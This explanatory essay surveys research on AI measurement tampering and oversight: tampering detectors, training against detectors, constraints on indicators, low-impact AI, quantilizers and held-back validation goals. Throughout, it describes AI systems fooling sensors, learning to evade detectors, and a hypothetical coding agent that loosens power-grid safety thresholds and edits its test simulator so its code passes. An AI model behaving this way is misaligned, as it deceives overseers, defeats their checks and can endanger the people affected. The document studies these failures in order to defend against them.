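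*Probing for evidence of tampering* uses untrusted examples whose readings disagree. If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty pedestal, something has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers train a probe to distinguish these mixed examples from trusted ones, leaving out the untrusted examples whose readings all agree. They then apply the probe to examples with only positive readings, hoping that successful tampering produces activations similar to those of partly failed tampering.

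Real and fake positives have the same readings, so information about the readings can't tell them apart. *Probing after concept erasure* removes that information from the activations. It averages the activations of untrusted examples with only positive readings, and separately averages those of the other untrusted examples. If n is the direction from the second average to the first, with length 1, the method replaces each activation z with

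z − (z · n) n.

This removes the part of z that lies along n. A new probe trained on the trusted set then has to rely on what remains, which may include information about the diamond.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* changes the predictor instead. The predictor has an output for each reading and another for whether all the readings are positive. The researchers keep training the individual outputs on all the data, but train the joint output only on trusted examples and on untrusted examples with at least one negative reading. Training then never rewards the joint output for responding to successful tampering, so that output might come to depend on the diamond alone. A check on the diamond dataset cast doubt on this explanation. Leaving out the training on untrusted examples with only positive readings gave an AUROC of 0.90, about the same as the full method's 0.89.

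Roger and colleagues also tried *dirtiness probing*, which trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones. It assumes that real positives look more like the trusted examples than fake ones do.

### Results on the four datasets

The methods did best on the diamond dataset, where four of them beat the simple baselines. For one trained model, Roger and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93 for a probe based on the consistency of the readings and 0.91 for dirtiness probing. They use a probe trained on the true outcomes as a ceiling. In discussing their results, they say the methods do not come close to this ceiling, but their summary table lists four that do.

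The diamond results also depend on data generated from templates. When Roger and colleagues replaced the Python keywords and symbols with random letters, the scores hardly changed, so the models seem to have relied mainly on patterns in the data rather than on their knowledge of Python. Those patterns could be an accident of how the researchers generated the programs, although the methods also worked on kinds of tampering left out of training.

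On the stories, all three kinds of probing described above beat the baselines, but exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. No method came near the ceiling, which was almost perfect. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering also clearly beat the baselines but fell far short of the ceiling.

No method beat the simplest baselines on function correctness, the dataset closest to a problem that developers already face. The language model was bad at predicting whether each test would pass, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the individual readings in the diamond dataset. If the model can't predict what a program does, its activations may contain little knowledge to extract. Even a probe trained on the true outcomes did badly compared with its results on the other datasets.

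### Disagreement and traces

Probing for evidence of tampering works only if some tampering attempts fail and leave traces. If an AI guarding a diamond hacks only one of two cameras, or produces unconvincing footage for both, people have an example of tampering that they can recognize. When an honest attempt to protect the diamond fails, by contrast, every sensor usually shows that the diamond is gone.

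In the function dataset, readings often disagree because of ordinary bugs. A program may pass four tests and fail a fifth, so a probe trained on mixed results learns to recognize bugs that tests can catch, but the developer wants it to recognize bugs that every test misses. Readings in the text dataset can also disagree by chance. Roger and colleagues consider both datasets less realistic for this reason, and they don't know whether the poor results come from this feature of the datasets or from a weakness in the methods.

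Traces of tampering may also disappear as AI systems improve. Suppose a system has to fool three sensors and succeeds with each one independently 90 percent of the time. The sensors then disagree after 27 percent of its attempts. If it succeeds 99 percent of the time, they disagree after 3 percent, and at 99.9 percent, after only 0.3 percent. Reinforcement learning tends to make disagreement rarer, because mixed readings earn less reward than readings that are all positive. Roger and colleagues suggest having people create examples of partial tampering, or training a copy of the system to tamper carelessly in a safer environment. Both remedies assume that these artificial examples resemble the system's own successful tampering.

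Another possible clue is why the readings agree. Cameras filming a safe diamond agree because they all depend on the same diamond, while cameras that someone has tampered with agree because each carries a matching forgery. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* considers how to distinguish these cases. As Roger and colleagues explain the idea, a program would analyze how the predictor arrives at one reading in trusted cases, then use that analysis to predict the other readings in a new case. If the predictor bases a positive reading on the diamond, the program can infer that the other readings will be positive too. If the predictor arrives at the reading in an unfamiliar way, the program cannot infer the others, and the case counts as an anomaly.

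This clue works without a failed attempt, but only if the predictor determines whether the diamond is there and uses the answer for every reading. A predictor might not do this. For example, it could predict a test result by examining only the lines of code that the test runs, without ever representing whether the whole program is correct. The predictor might also use different calculations for complicated cases than for trusted ones, even when nobody has tampered with anything.

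Neither clue is available from a single yes-or-no reading, though a single video may contain enough detail to reveal inconsistencies. Outside interference can also be mistaken for tampering by the AI, as when a thief attacks the cameras and the AI successfully defends them. Some tasks don't produce suitable readings at all. People can check within days whether a power plant is generating electricity or buying it elsewhere, but they may be unable to judge the intermediate results of a long research project.

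### Later results

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents an approach that does not rely on traces. Trusted data can't determine whether a classifier has learned the outcome or the readings, so the researchers train two classifiers at once and use unlabeled examples to push them towards different interpretations of the same labels.

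Suppose classifier A gives a probability of 0.4 that an untrusted example contains a diamond, and classifier B gives 0.7. The probability that A answers no and B answers yes is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the classifiers give 0.9 and 0.95, it is only 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.10. The method selects the examples with the highest probabilities of this disagreement and trains A to answer no and B to answer yes on them, while both continue to fit the trusted labels. If the researchers assume that at least 10 percent of 1,000 examples are fake positives, the method selects 100 and leaves the rest alone, because the two interpretations should agree on most examples. The training is meant to make A track the diamond and B track the readings.

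Daniels and colleagues tested this method on the diamonds and the stories without using any of the untrusted readings. They also reran the older method, probing for evidence of tampering. On the diamonds, the new method came within 0.01 of the older probe. On the stories, it scored well above the baselines but below the probe. The probe remained the best method on both datasets and scored higher than it had in 2023. The last column below is an estimate of how many real positives a developer would lose by setting the threshold so that 5 percent of fake positives get through. It assumes that both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread.

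| Dataset | AUROC of the tampering probe | Real positives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault, 2023 | 0.95 | 25% |
| Diamond in a vault, 2025 rerun | 0.985 | 8% |
| Generated stories, 2023 | 0.86 | 55% |
| Generated stories, 2025 rerun | 0.961 | 20% |

These differences would matter in practice, but Daniels and colleagues suspect that they come from small changes in how the predictor was trained, not from a better method. They warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. They also didn't test function correctness, the hardest part of the benchmark, so their results don't show whether it can be solved any better than in 2023.

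Selective disagreement requires researchers to assume a minimum share of fake positives, and the method is sensitive to this choice. The classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant while still fitting the trusted labels. The method's results are most useful for cases where an AI is too skilled to leave failed attempts behind, because they show that a detector can do fairly well without such attempts.

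EleutherAI, a research group, has studied detectors of anomalous behavior by training them on easy examples and testing them on hard ones. In its original task, a detector could score perfectly just by detecting whether the prompt contained the name Alice or Bob, so a high score was weak evidence that it would detect subtle tampering. The group then made the task harder by using two varied sets of names, with no names shared between the trusted data and the test.

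### Training against the detector

A developer with a detector will want to use it in training, rewarding the AI only when the readings are good and the detector finds no tampering. Roger and colleagues intend their methods for this purpose, and they argue that developers can tolerate some undetected tampering as long as the detector learns from its failures and eventually reduces it to zero. A detector can also evaluate a plan before anyone carries it out, because it requires only the plan, not the actual readings.

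The detector's verdict is also a reading, so an AI can earn reward by getting a good verdict for a bad outcome. If honest work succeeds 60 percent of the time and the detector accepts 75 percent of real positives, honest work earns a reward 45 percent of the time. If tampering fools all the sensors 99 percent of the time but the detector accepts only 5 percent of fake positives, tampering earns a reward about 5 percent of the time, so training favors honest work.

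But the 5 percent is an average over the kinds of tampering in the test data. If the detector misses one unusual kind 80 percent of the time, that kind earns a reward in 79 percent of attempts. Once the AI finds it, training favors it over honest work. The detector's AUROC on the old data would stay the same, because the old data contain few examples of that kind of tampering. If the detector reads the activations of the same network that chooses the actions, training could also change those activations until tampering no longer shows up in them.

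The benchmark scores don't measure how well a detector works under this pressure. Roger and colleagues wrote the examples in advance, and no AI was trying to evade detection, unlike the agents that investigated their own scorer in July 2026. Roger and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose testing detectors against reinforcement learning agents that have an incentive to avoid them. Christiano and colleagues' reporter would face the same pressure, because a search for plans it approves will also find plans it wrongly approves. A developer could instead keep the detector out of training and use it only to choose cases for people to inspect. The detector's results would then remain better evidence, but the developer would need another way to train the AI not to tamper.

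## Limits on indicators instead of targets

A developer who rewards an AI for a detector's approval gives it a reason to look for ways around the detector. This pressure is weaker if a reading only has to stay within a limit while the AI pursues something else. In general form, the AI's task is to

maximize R subject to M_i ≤ c_i for every i,

where R is whatever the AI pursues, each M_i is a reading, and c_i is the limit on that reading. R can be an outcome or another indicator. A limit can also be a floor that the reading must not fall below.

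### A plant with an emissions gauge

An industrial plant earns 10x − 0.05x² from an output of x units, and its emissions also equal x. Without a limit, it runs at 100 and earns 500. If a regulator requires the plant's emissions gauge to show no more than 50, the plant cuts its output to 50 and earns 375. One more unit of output would then be worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5, which economists call the limit's *shadow price*. The limit is a *binding constraint* because the plant would emit more than 50 without it.

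Suppose the plant can lower the gauge's reading at a cost of 2 per unit. Each extra unit of output is worth more than 2 until the plant reaches 80, so it runs at 80, spends 60 on lowering the reading to 50, and nets 420. The gauge shows full compliance while real emissions are 60 percent above the limit.

If the limit were 120, the plant would run at 100 and have no reason to tamper with the gauge. Such a limit is called *slack*. A reward for low readings never becomes slack, because a lower reading always increases it. The table compares the limits with a charge of 5 per unit on the gauge, which amounts to a reward for low readings.

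| Rule | Can the plant lower the reading? | Output and real emissions | Reading | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Limit of 50 | No | 50 | 50 | 375 |
| Limit of 50 | Yes, for 2 per unit | 80 | 50 | 420 |
| Limit of 120 | Yes, for 2 per unit | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Charge of 5 per unit | No | 50 | 50 | 125 |
| Charge of 5 per unit | Yes, for 2 per unit | 80 | 0 | 320 |

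When the plant can tamper with the gauge, it lowers the reading to 0 under the charge but only to 50 under the limit. Real emissions are 80 either way, so the limit reduces how much the plant falsifies the reading but not how much it pollutes.

A binding limit doesn't always lead to tampering. With a limit of 85, one more unit of output is worth only 1.5, which is less than the cost of hiding it. The incentive to tamper also shrinks quickly as the limit gets looser. If the plant could freeze the gauge for a single payment, it would pay at most the earnings it loses under a limit of c, or 0.05(100 − c)². This is 125 for a limit of 50 and 5 for a limit of 90, but a limit of 90 also does little to reduce emissions.

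A commenter on *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, describes a similar effect in schools. If teachers earn more for every extra point their students score, they all gain by teaching to the test. If students only have to reach a pass mark, good teachers who care about real learning can expect to get them there honestly, and only weak teachers need tricks. A reply points out that this isn't guaranteed, since all the teachers might still exploit the test as far as they can.

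Measurement errors also matter more when a limit binds. If 100 designs for the plant each actually emit 60 units, and their gauges have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one gauge reads 50 or less. The design with that gauge would earn 420 instead of 375, so a planner maximizing profit within the limit would prefer it to one that actually complies.

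Limits on readings are easy to check, because an inspector can compare the gauge with the limit of 50 without knowing the plant's finances or plans. An ontology shift doesn't affect these limits, because they refer only to the number on the gauge.

### Training language models under limits

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that what a limit guarantees depends on which quantity is limited. A limit on KL divergence restricts how far a language model's behavior moves. A limit on how much of a prompt an engineer may edit restricts only the text, so someone still has to test how the edit changes behavior. The paper adds that hard limits can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty can. For example, a model can't edit test files that it has no permission to change, whereas a penalty only discourages it from editing them.

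In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used limits to stop a language model from optimizing its rewards too far. They trained GPT-2, a small early model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as informing or asking. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other automatic measures of quality and variety.

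Training on either reward alone first raised this evaluation score and then lowered it. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point the reward's *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best combination of reward scores differs from the two separate proxy points. The researchers estimated this combination by fitting a surface to the results of several training runs, then used it to set limits.

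The algorithm enforces a limit during training by giving it an adjustable weight called a *Lagrange multiplier*, which plays the same role as the shadow price of the plant's limit. While a score is below its floor, the weight rises, which puts more emphasis on raising that score. Once the score passes the floor, the weight falls and the emphasis shifts back to the main objective.

| Version | Main objective | Limit on each reward | Result |
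|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Raise a weighted sum of the rewards while staying close to the starting model | None | Worse than floors or exact targets |
| Ceilings | Raise a weighted sum of the rewards | At most its proxy point | Also worse than floors or exact targets |
| Floors | Stay close to the starting model | At least its proxy point | Nearly the best, but one reward rose past its proxy point |
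| Exact targets | Stay close to the starting model | Equal to its proxy point | Best at the end of training, by a small margin |

The version with ceilings most directly applies "maximize but not too much". Moskovitz and colleagues think it did worse because the main objective raised the same scores that the limits held down, which made training unstable. In the two best versions, the main objective was to keep the model close to its starting point, and the rewards served only as conditions.

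These limits let one score keep rising after another has reached its proxy point, whereas early stopping ends all training at once. The version with exact targets also remained more stable than ordinary training when both ran for three times as long. However, the limits had to be accurate. Setting them 10 percent too low made performance level off early, and setting them 10 percent too high led to overoptimization.

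Finding the right limits requires some access to the true objective, or at least to a better measure of it than the rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the limits within a single run by checking the evaluation score at intervals, which saved a lot of computation. Their experiments used one small model, two rewards and no human ratings, so they are weak evidence about current systems. They also did not test tampering, because the model could not alter its reward models.

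Later papers examine how reliably training enforces such limits. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that methods with adjustable weights guarantee the limits only for an average over training, and that nobody can average the parameters of a large model. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost of the model's answers exceeds a threshold. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps one main objective, sets minimum levels for the others, and seeks a guarantee for the final model instead of the average.

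Even a reliable limit on expected cost allows some bad answers. If a harmful answer has a cost of 100 and a harmless one has a cost of 0, an average limit of 0.1 permits one harmful answer in every thousand. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* rejects the alternative, a limit on each answer, because training would then depend on the worst violation and become brittle.

*IR³* (2026) applies a limit to reward hacking itself. It estimates how much of a model's reward comes from exploits and sets a ceiling on that amount. The weight on the ceiling rises when the estimate is above the ceiling and falls when the estimate is below it. Exploits that the estimate misses don't count towards the ceiling, so this limit also depends on the accuracy of its measurement.

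### Limits on millions of variables

An AI that keeps a few readings within limits can still do damage elsewhere. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) propose restricting an AI's effect on so many variables that it could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Their examples include air pressure in Dhaka, night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io, and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect that a superintelligent AI would require millions or billions of such variables.

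Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. This is a penalty and not a strict limit, but it can work like one because u has a maximum. If u lies between 0 and 1 and μ is 10, the AI would rather do nothing than cause an impact above 0.1.

To measure impact, the AI compares two predictions. The signal that turns it on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through, and let v be a possible combination of values for all the variables. One proposed measure is

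R = max |P(v | X) − P(v | not X)|,

the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination.

When there are many readings, some can break simple limits by chance. If each of 1,000 independent readings leaves its normal range 0.1 percent of the time, at least one is outside its range 63 percent of the time, even when the AI does nothing. Comparing predictions avoids this problem because such fluctuations are equally likely with and without the AI, so they don't affect R.

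The comparison also excludes effects that the AI can't foresee. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this happens to decide a close election. The AI couldn't have predicted this, so its impact still counts as low.

However, the formula can give a large change a low score. Suppose a million combinations are equally likely without the AI, and the AI makes a million entirely different ones equally likely instead. The whole predicted future has changed, but each combination's probability has changed by only one in a million, so R is also one in a million. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would give 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein say other versions of the measure could also work, and they suggest comparing the general shapes of the two predictions.

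The variables don't need exact definitions. For instance, the designers could define the stock exchange figures as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but that noise would still help to distinguish different worlds. The designers therefore avoid much of the work of translating human concepts into the AI's world model. However, R is harder to check than a gauge, because the AI calculates it from its own predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an AI able to modify itself might change the part that makes these predictions.

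Getting useful work from such an AI is also difficult. Designers could start with a very high μ, at which the AI does nothing, and gradually lower it. But the AI could go from doing nothing to doing something dangerous in a single step. There may be no safe setting, since even the news that the AI had done something could affect later research and policy.

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest exceptions for particular effects. In one example, an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks. If the AI is off, a random choice replaces its recommendation. The owners will announce success if the chosen stock does better than all the others. The AI must make the world where its advice leads to this announcement resemble the world where a random choice does. It can then pick the best stock but gains nothing by taking over the market.

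The announcement is an indicator, and Armstrong and Levinstein say it would be very dangerous to tell the AI to make it happen. Using the announcement as a condition for comparing two worlds is much safer. In a world without the AI, people normally announce success because the stock has done well. If the AI forged the announcement, the world with the AI would no longer resemble the world without it.

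Another proposal splits a task between two AIs. For example, to deflect an asteroid with a laser, one AI calculates the horizontal aim and the other the vertical aim. Each AI's goal covers only worlds in which the other is off, where the laser would miss and a correct answer would have little impact. Both are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid. This works only if neither AI learns that the other is active. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, still considers low impact promising but finds many unsolved problems in defining and implementing it.

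### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits how strongly an indicator can influence the choice of action. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that designers consider fairly safe, such as the actions people take. It ranks these actions by their score on the indicator and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 10 percent when q = 0.1.

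No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If D(a) is the base probability of an action a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and c(a) is a cost that is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) c(a).

When q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times what it is under the base distribution, even if nobody has listed or measured the costs.

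MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If one in a million human trading plans would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses such a plan at most one time in 100,000. A maximizer would choose one every time if those plans had the highest expected profit.

*Explained simply quantilizers* notes that the guarantee weakens if the AI quantilizes each day's trading separately, because errors on different days can combine. Suppose a crash requires one particular action on each of ten days, and people take each action independently one time in ten. They would complete the series once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent each day could take the required action every time if that action always ranked highest. To avoid this, the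 AI would have to quantilize over complete ten-day plans.

Designers also have to choose q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides an action's true value into its proxy score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. It assumes that human demonstrations have an average hidden loss of at most k. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q.

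For example, suppose the demonstrations' proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and k is 2. The average score of the top fraction q is 100 − 50q, so the guaranteed value is 100 − 50q − 2/q. This is highest at q = 0.2, where it is 80. Plain imitation, with q = 1, guarantees 48. Picking from the top 1 percent guarantees only −100.5, because the worst hidden losses might all be in that 1 percent. If k is 50 or more, plain imitation gives the best guarantee.

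The result holds only if the hidden part has an upper limit. If human actions sometimes have enormous hidden benefits, these could offset enormous hidden harms in the average. The actions with the highest proxy scores might then include the harms but not the benefits, in which case only plain imitation guarantees anything. *When to use quantilization* describes this as a realistic danger for fully general AI systems, whose actions can have complex effects far into the future, and suggests that quantilizers might suit narrower tasks.

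A quantilizer spreads its choices over many actions, whereas an agent that maximizes a combination of the proxy score and similarity to human behavior tends to settle on a single action. If that action does huge harm that the proxy score doesn't measure, nothing limits how often the agent chooses it.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to reach the top of a hill but earned proxy reward for how far right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned proxy reward for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy was the score, but the designers didn't want the system to trap the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained by reinforcement learning earned high proxy reward but did badly at the real task in all three, and the quantilizers did better each time.

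Quantilizers had less success against simple imitation. They clearly beat it only in the hopping task, using the top 1 percent of the demonstrations (about 38 of 3,835), and did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Only the pinball game met the conditions for the guarantee, so the theory did not predict where quantilizers would help most. The quantilizers tested learned from limited samples of human play and only approximated the theoretical design.

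### Checks that the planner doesn't optimize

In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen suggests another use for conditions on a plan. Developers of machine learning systems hold back some data to check whether a model has learned a general pattern or only fitted its training examples. Gillen proposes holding back part of a goal in the same way. Designers would describe what they want in many overlapping ways, give the planner some descriptions, and keep the others as a *validation goal*.

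If the goal is to have hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes, the validation goal might require normal use of energy and water, no loud noises, and no change in the number of people in the house. For an AI that copies a strawberry cell by cell, the designers could have it optimize the copy's appearance and chemical composition, among other things. For validation, they would hold back the number and type of the copy's cells, a ban on machines that copy themselves, and limits on changes outside the room. A plan that meets these conditions without being optimized for them probably doesn't exploit a flaw in the goal.

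Suppose one plan in ten exploits such a flaw, and the validation goal rejects 80 percent of these plans and 5 percent of the sound ones. A plan that passes then has about a 2 percent chance of exploiting a flaw. But if the planner optimizes its plan to pass, every flawed plan may get through, and the chance returns to about 10 percent. Designers who keep revising the goal until a plan passes can similarly weaken the check.

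A planner that knows about the check will treat it as an obstacle, so Gillen proposes giving the agent a conditional goal, which is to pursue the main goal if the designers specified it correctly and otherwise shut down. To find out whether they did, the agent works out the plan it would make for the main goal alone and tests that plan against the validation goal. While making this plan, it must assume that it will carry it out immediately, without any check.

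The agent knows it could rig the test, but Gillen argues that it would not want to, just as a patient wants an accurate medical test to choose the right treatment. A commenter objected that accurate results help the agent only if it already wants what its designers really want. Gillen replied that the conditional goal itself makes the information useful. This requires the agent to treat the correctness of its goal as a fact it can't influence, and he admits that specifying such a belief could be very difficult. As a precaution, he would make shutdown worth more to the agent than completing the task. An agent that rigged the test would then make itself fail and shut down, which would make it useless but not dangerous.

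Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made the more general objection that clever, unexpected solutions have the same structure as exploiting a flaw in a goal. He argued that people call a solution clever only because they like the result. People want AI systems to find such solutions, so a system that blocks exploits would also block some valuable discoveries.

Gillen replied that an exploit relies on a difference between the stated goal and the real one, and that more information about the real goal can reveal the exploit. A validation goal that contains only things people want would not rule out a good solution. Byrnes then distinguished conditions that people want for their own sake from conditions that only describe how they expect the AI to do the task. Gillen's coffee example included both. Most people would want the AI to make coffee quietly, but requiring it to use the kettle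 would rule out a better method.

Byrnes and Gillen ended close to agreement. Byrnes supported holding back redundant conditions, provided that a violation leads to a serious response, such as redesigning the goal. Gillen accepted that some of his conditions might have described what he expected rather than what he wanted. Used this way, a limit serves mainly as an alarm, and it can do so even when it doesn't constrain an honest system, because a violation then shows that something unusual has happened.

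### Faulty gauges, missing gauges and altered limits

Extra gauges can make tampering unprofitable. If the plant has two gauges and must pay 2 per unit to lower each reading, hiding one more unit costs 4, and the plant runs at 60. With three gauges, hiding a unit costs 6, which is more than the 5 the plant would gain, so it stays at 50 and leaves the gauges alone. But if all three gauges send their readings through the same recorder, the plant can alter the recorder's output for 2 per unit and run at 80 again.

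Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge an extreme case of this weakness. An AI powerful enough to control the world could set all of their variables to any values, so the variables are useful only for stopping the AI before it gains that much power.

A broken gauge is also easier to miss under a limit. If the plant earned rewards for lowering its emissions, a gauge stuck at 40 would soon look suspicious, because nothing the plant did would change the reading. Under a limit of 50, the same gauge would show compliance every year. An inspector can detect the fault by releasing a known quantity of gas near the gauge and checking whether the reading changes, but the plant could learn to recognize inspections and restore the gauge in time.

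Even accurate indicators don't help with harm that nobody measures. In Stuart Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), a robot crosses a room as fast as possible and runs over a baby in its way. Its designers add a penalty for hitting babies, so the robot takes the next fastest route and crushes some vases, which the designers also valued.

Armstrong suggests telling the robot that the baby is only one example of what people care about. The robot might estimate that one in six unknown objects matters and that it loses 10 points for hitting one that does. A nine-step route over two unknown objects then has an expected score of −9 − 2 × 10/6, or about −12.3. If people keep finding that they valued more objects than they had said, the robot can raise its estimate and take a safer route. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai objected that a permanently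 uncertain AI could waste vast resources on things people don't value. Armstrong thought this loss might be worth accepting to avoid a disaster.

Limits can still prevent much of the damage from an incomplete goal. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units among four attributes, a goal that includes only revenue and engagement produces a result worth 14.1, compared with the best possible 20. Adding a floor of 20 units each for diversity and well-being raises this to 19.9, although the floors are only rough guesses at the ideal 25. If the designers can't measure well-being, they can set a floor only for diversity. Well-being then still falls to zero, and the result is worth 17.1.

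A system may also change the limits themselves. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are deliberate shutdowns that protect the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, and it modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid then looks more reliable while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

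This example is hypothetical, though Marklund and colleagues compare it to reports of coding agents that modify tests to improve their benchmark results. More sensors would not have prevented the problem, because every sensor in the example works correctly. The owners could store the thresholds and the simulator where the agent has no permission to change them, but they would then have to review every legitimate change themselves, including changes to code that the agent was supposed to maintain.
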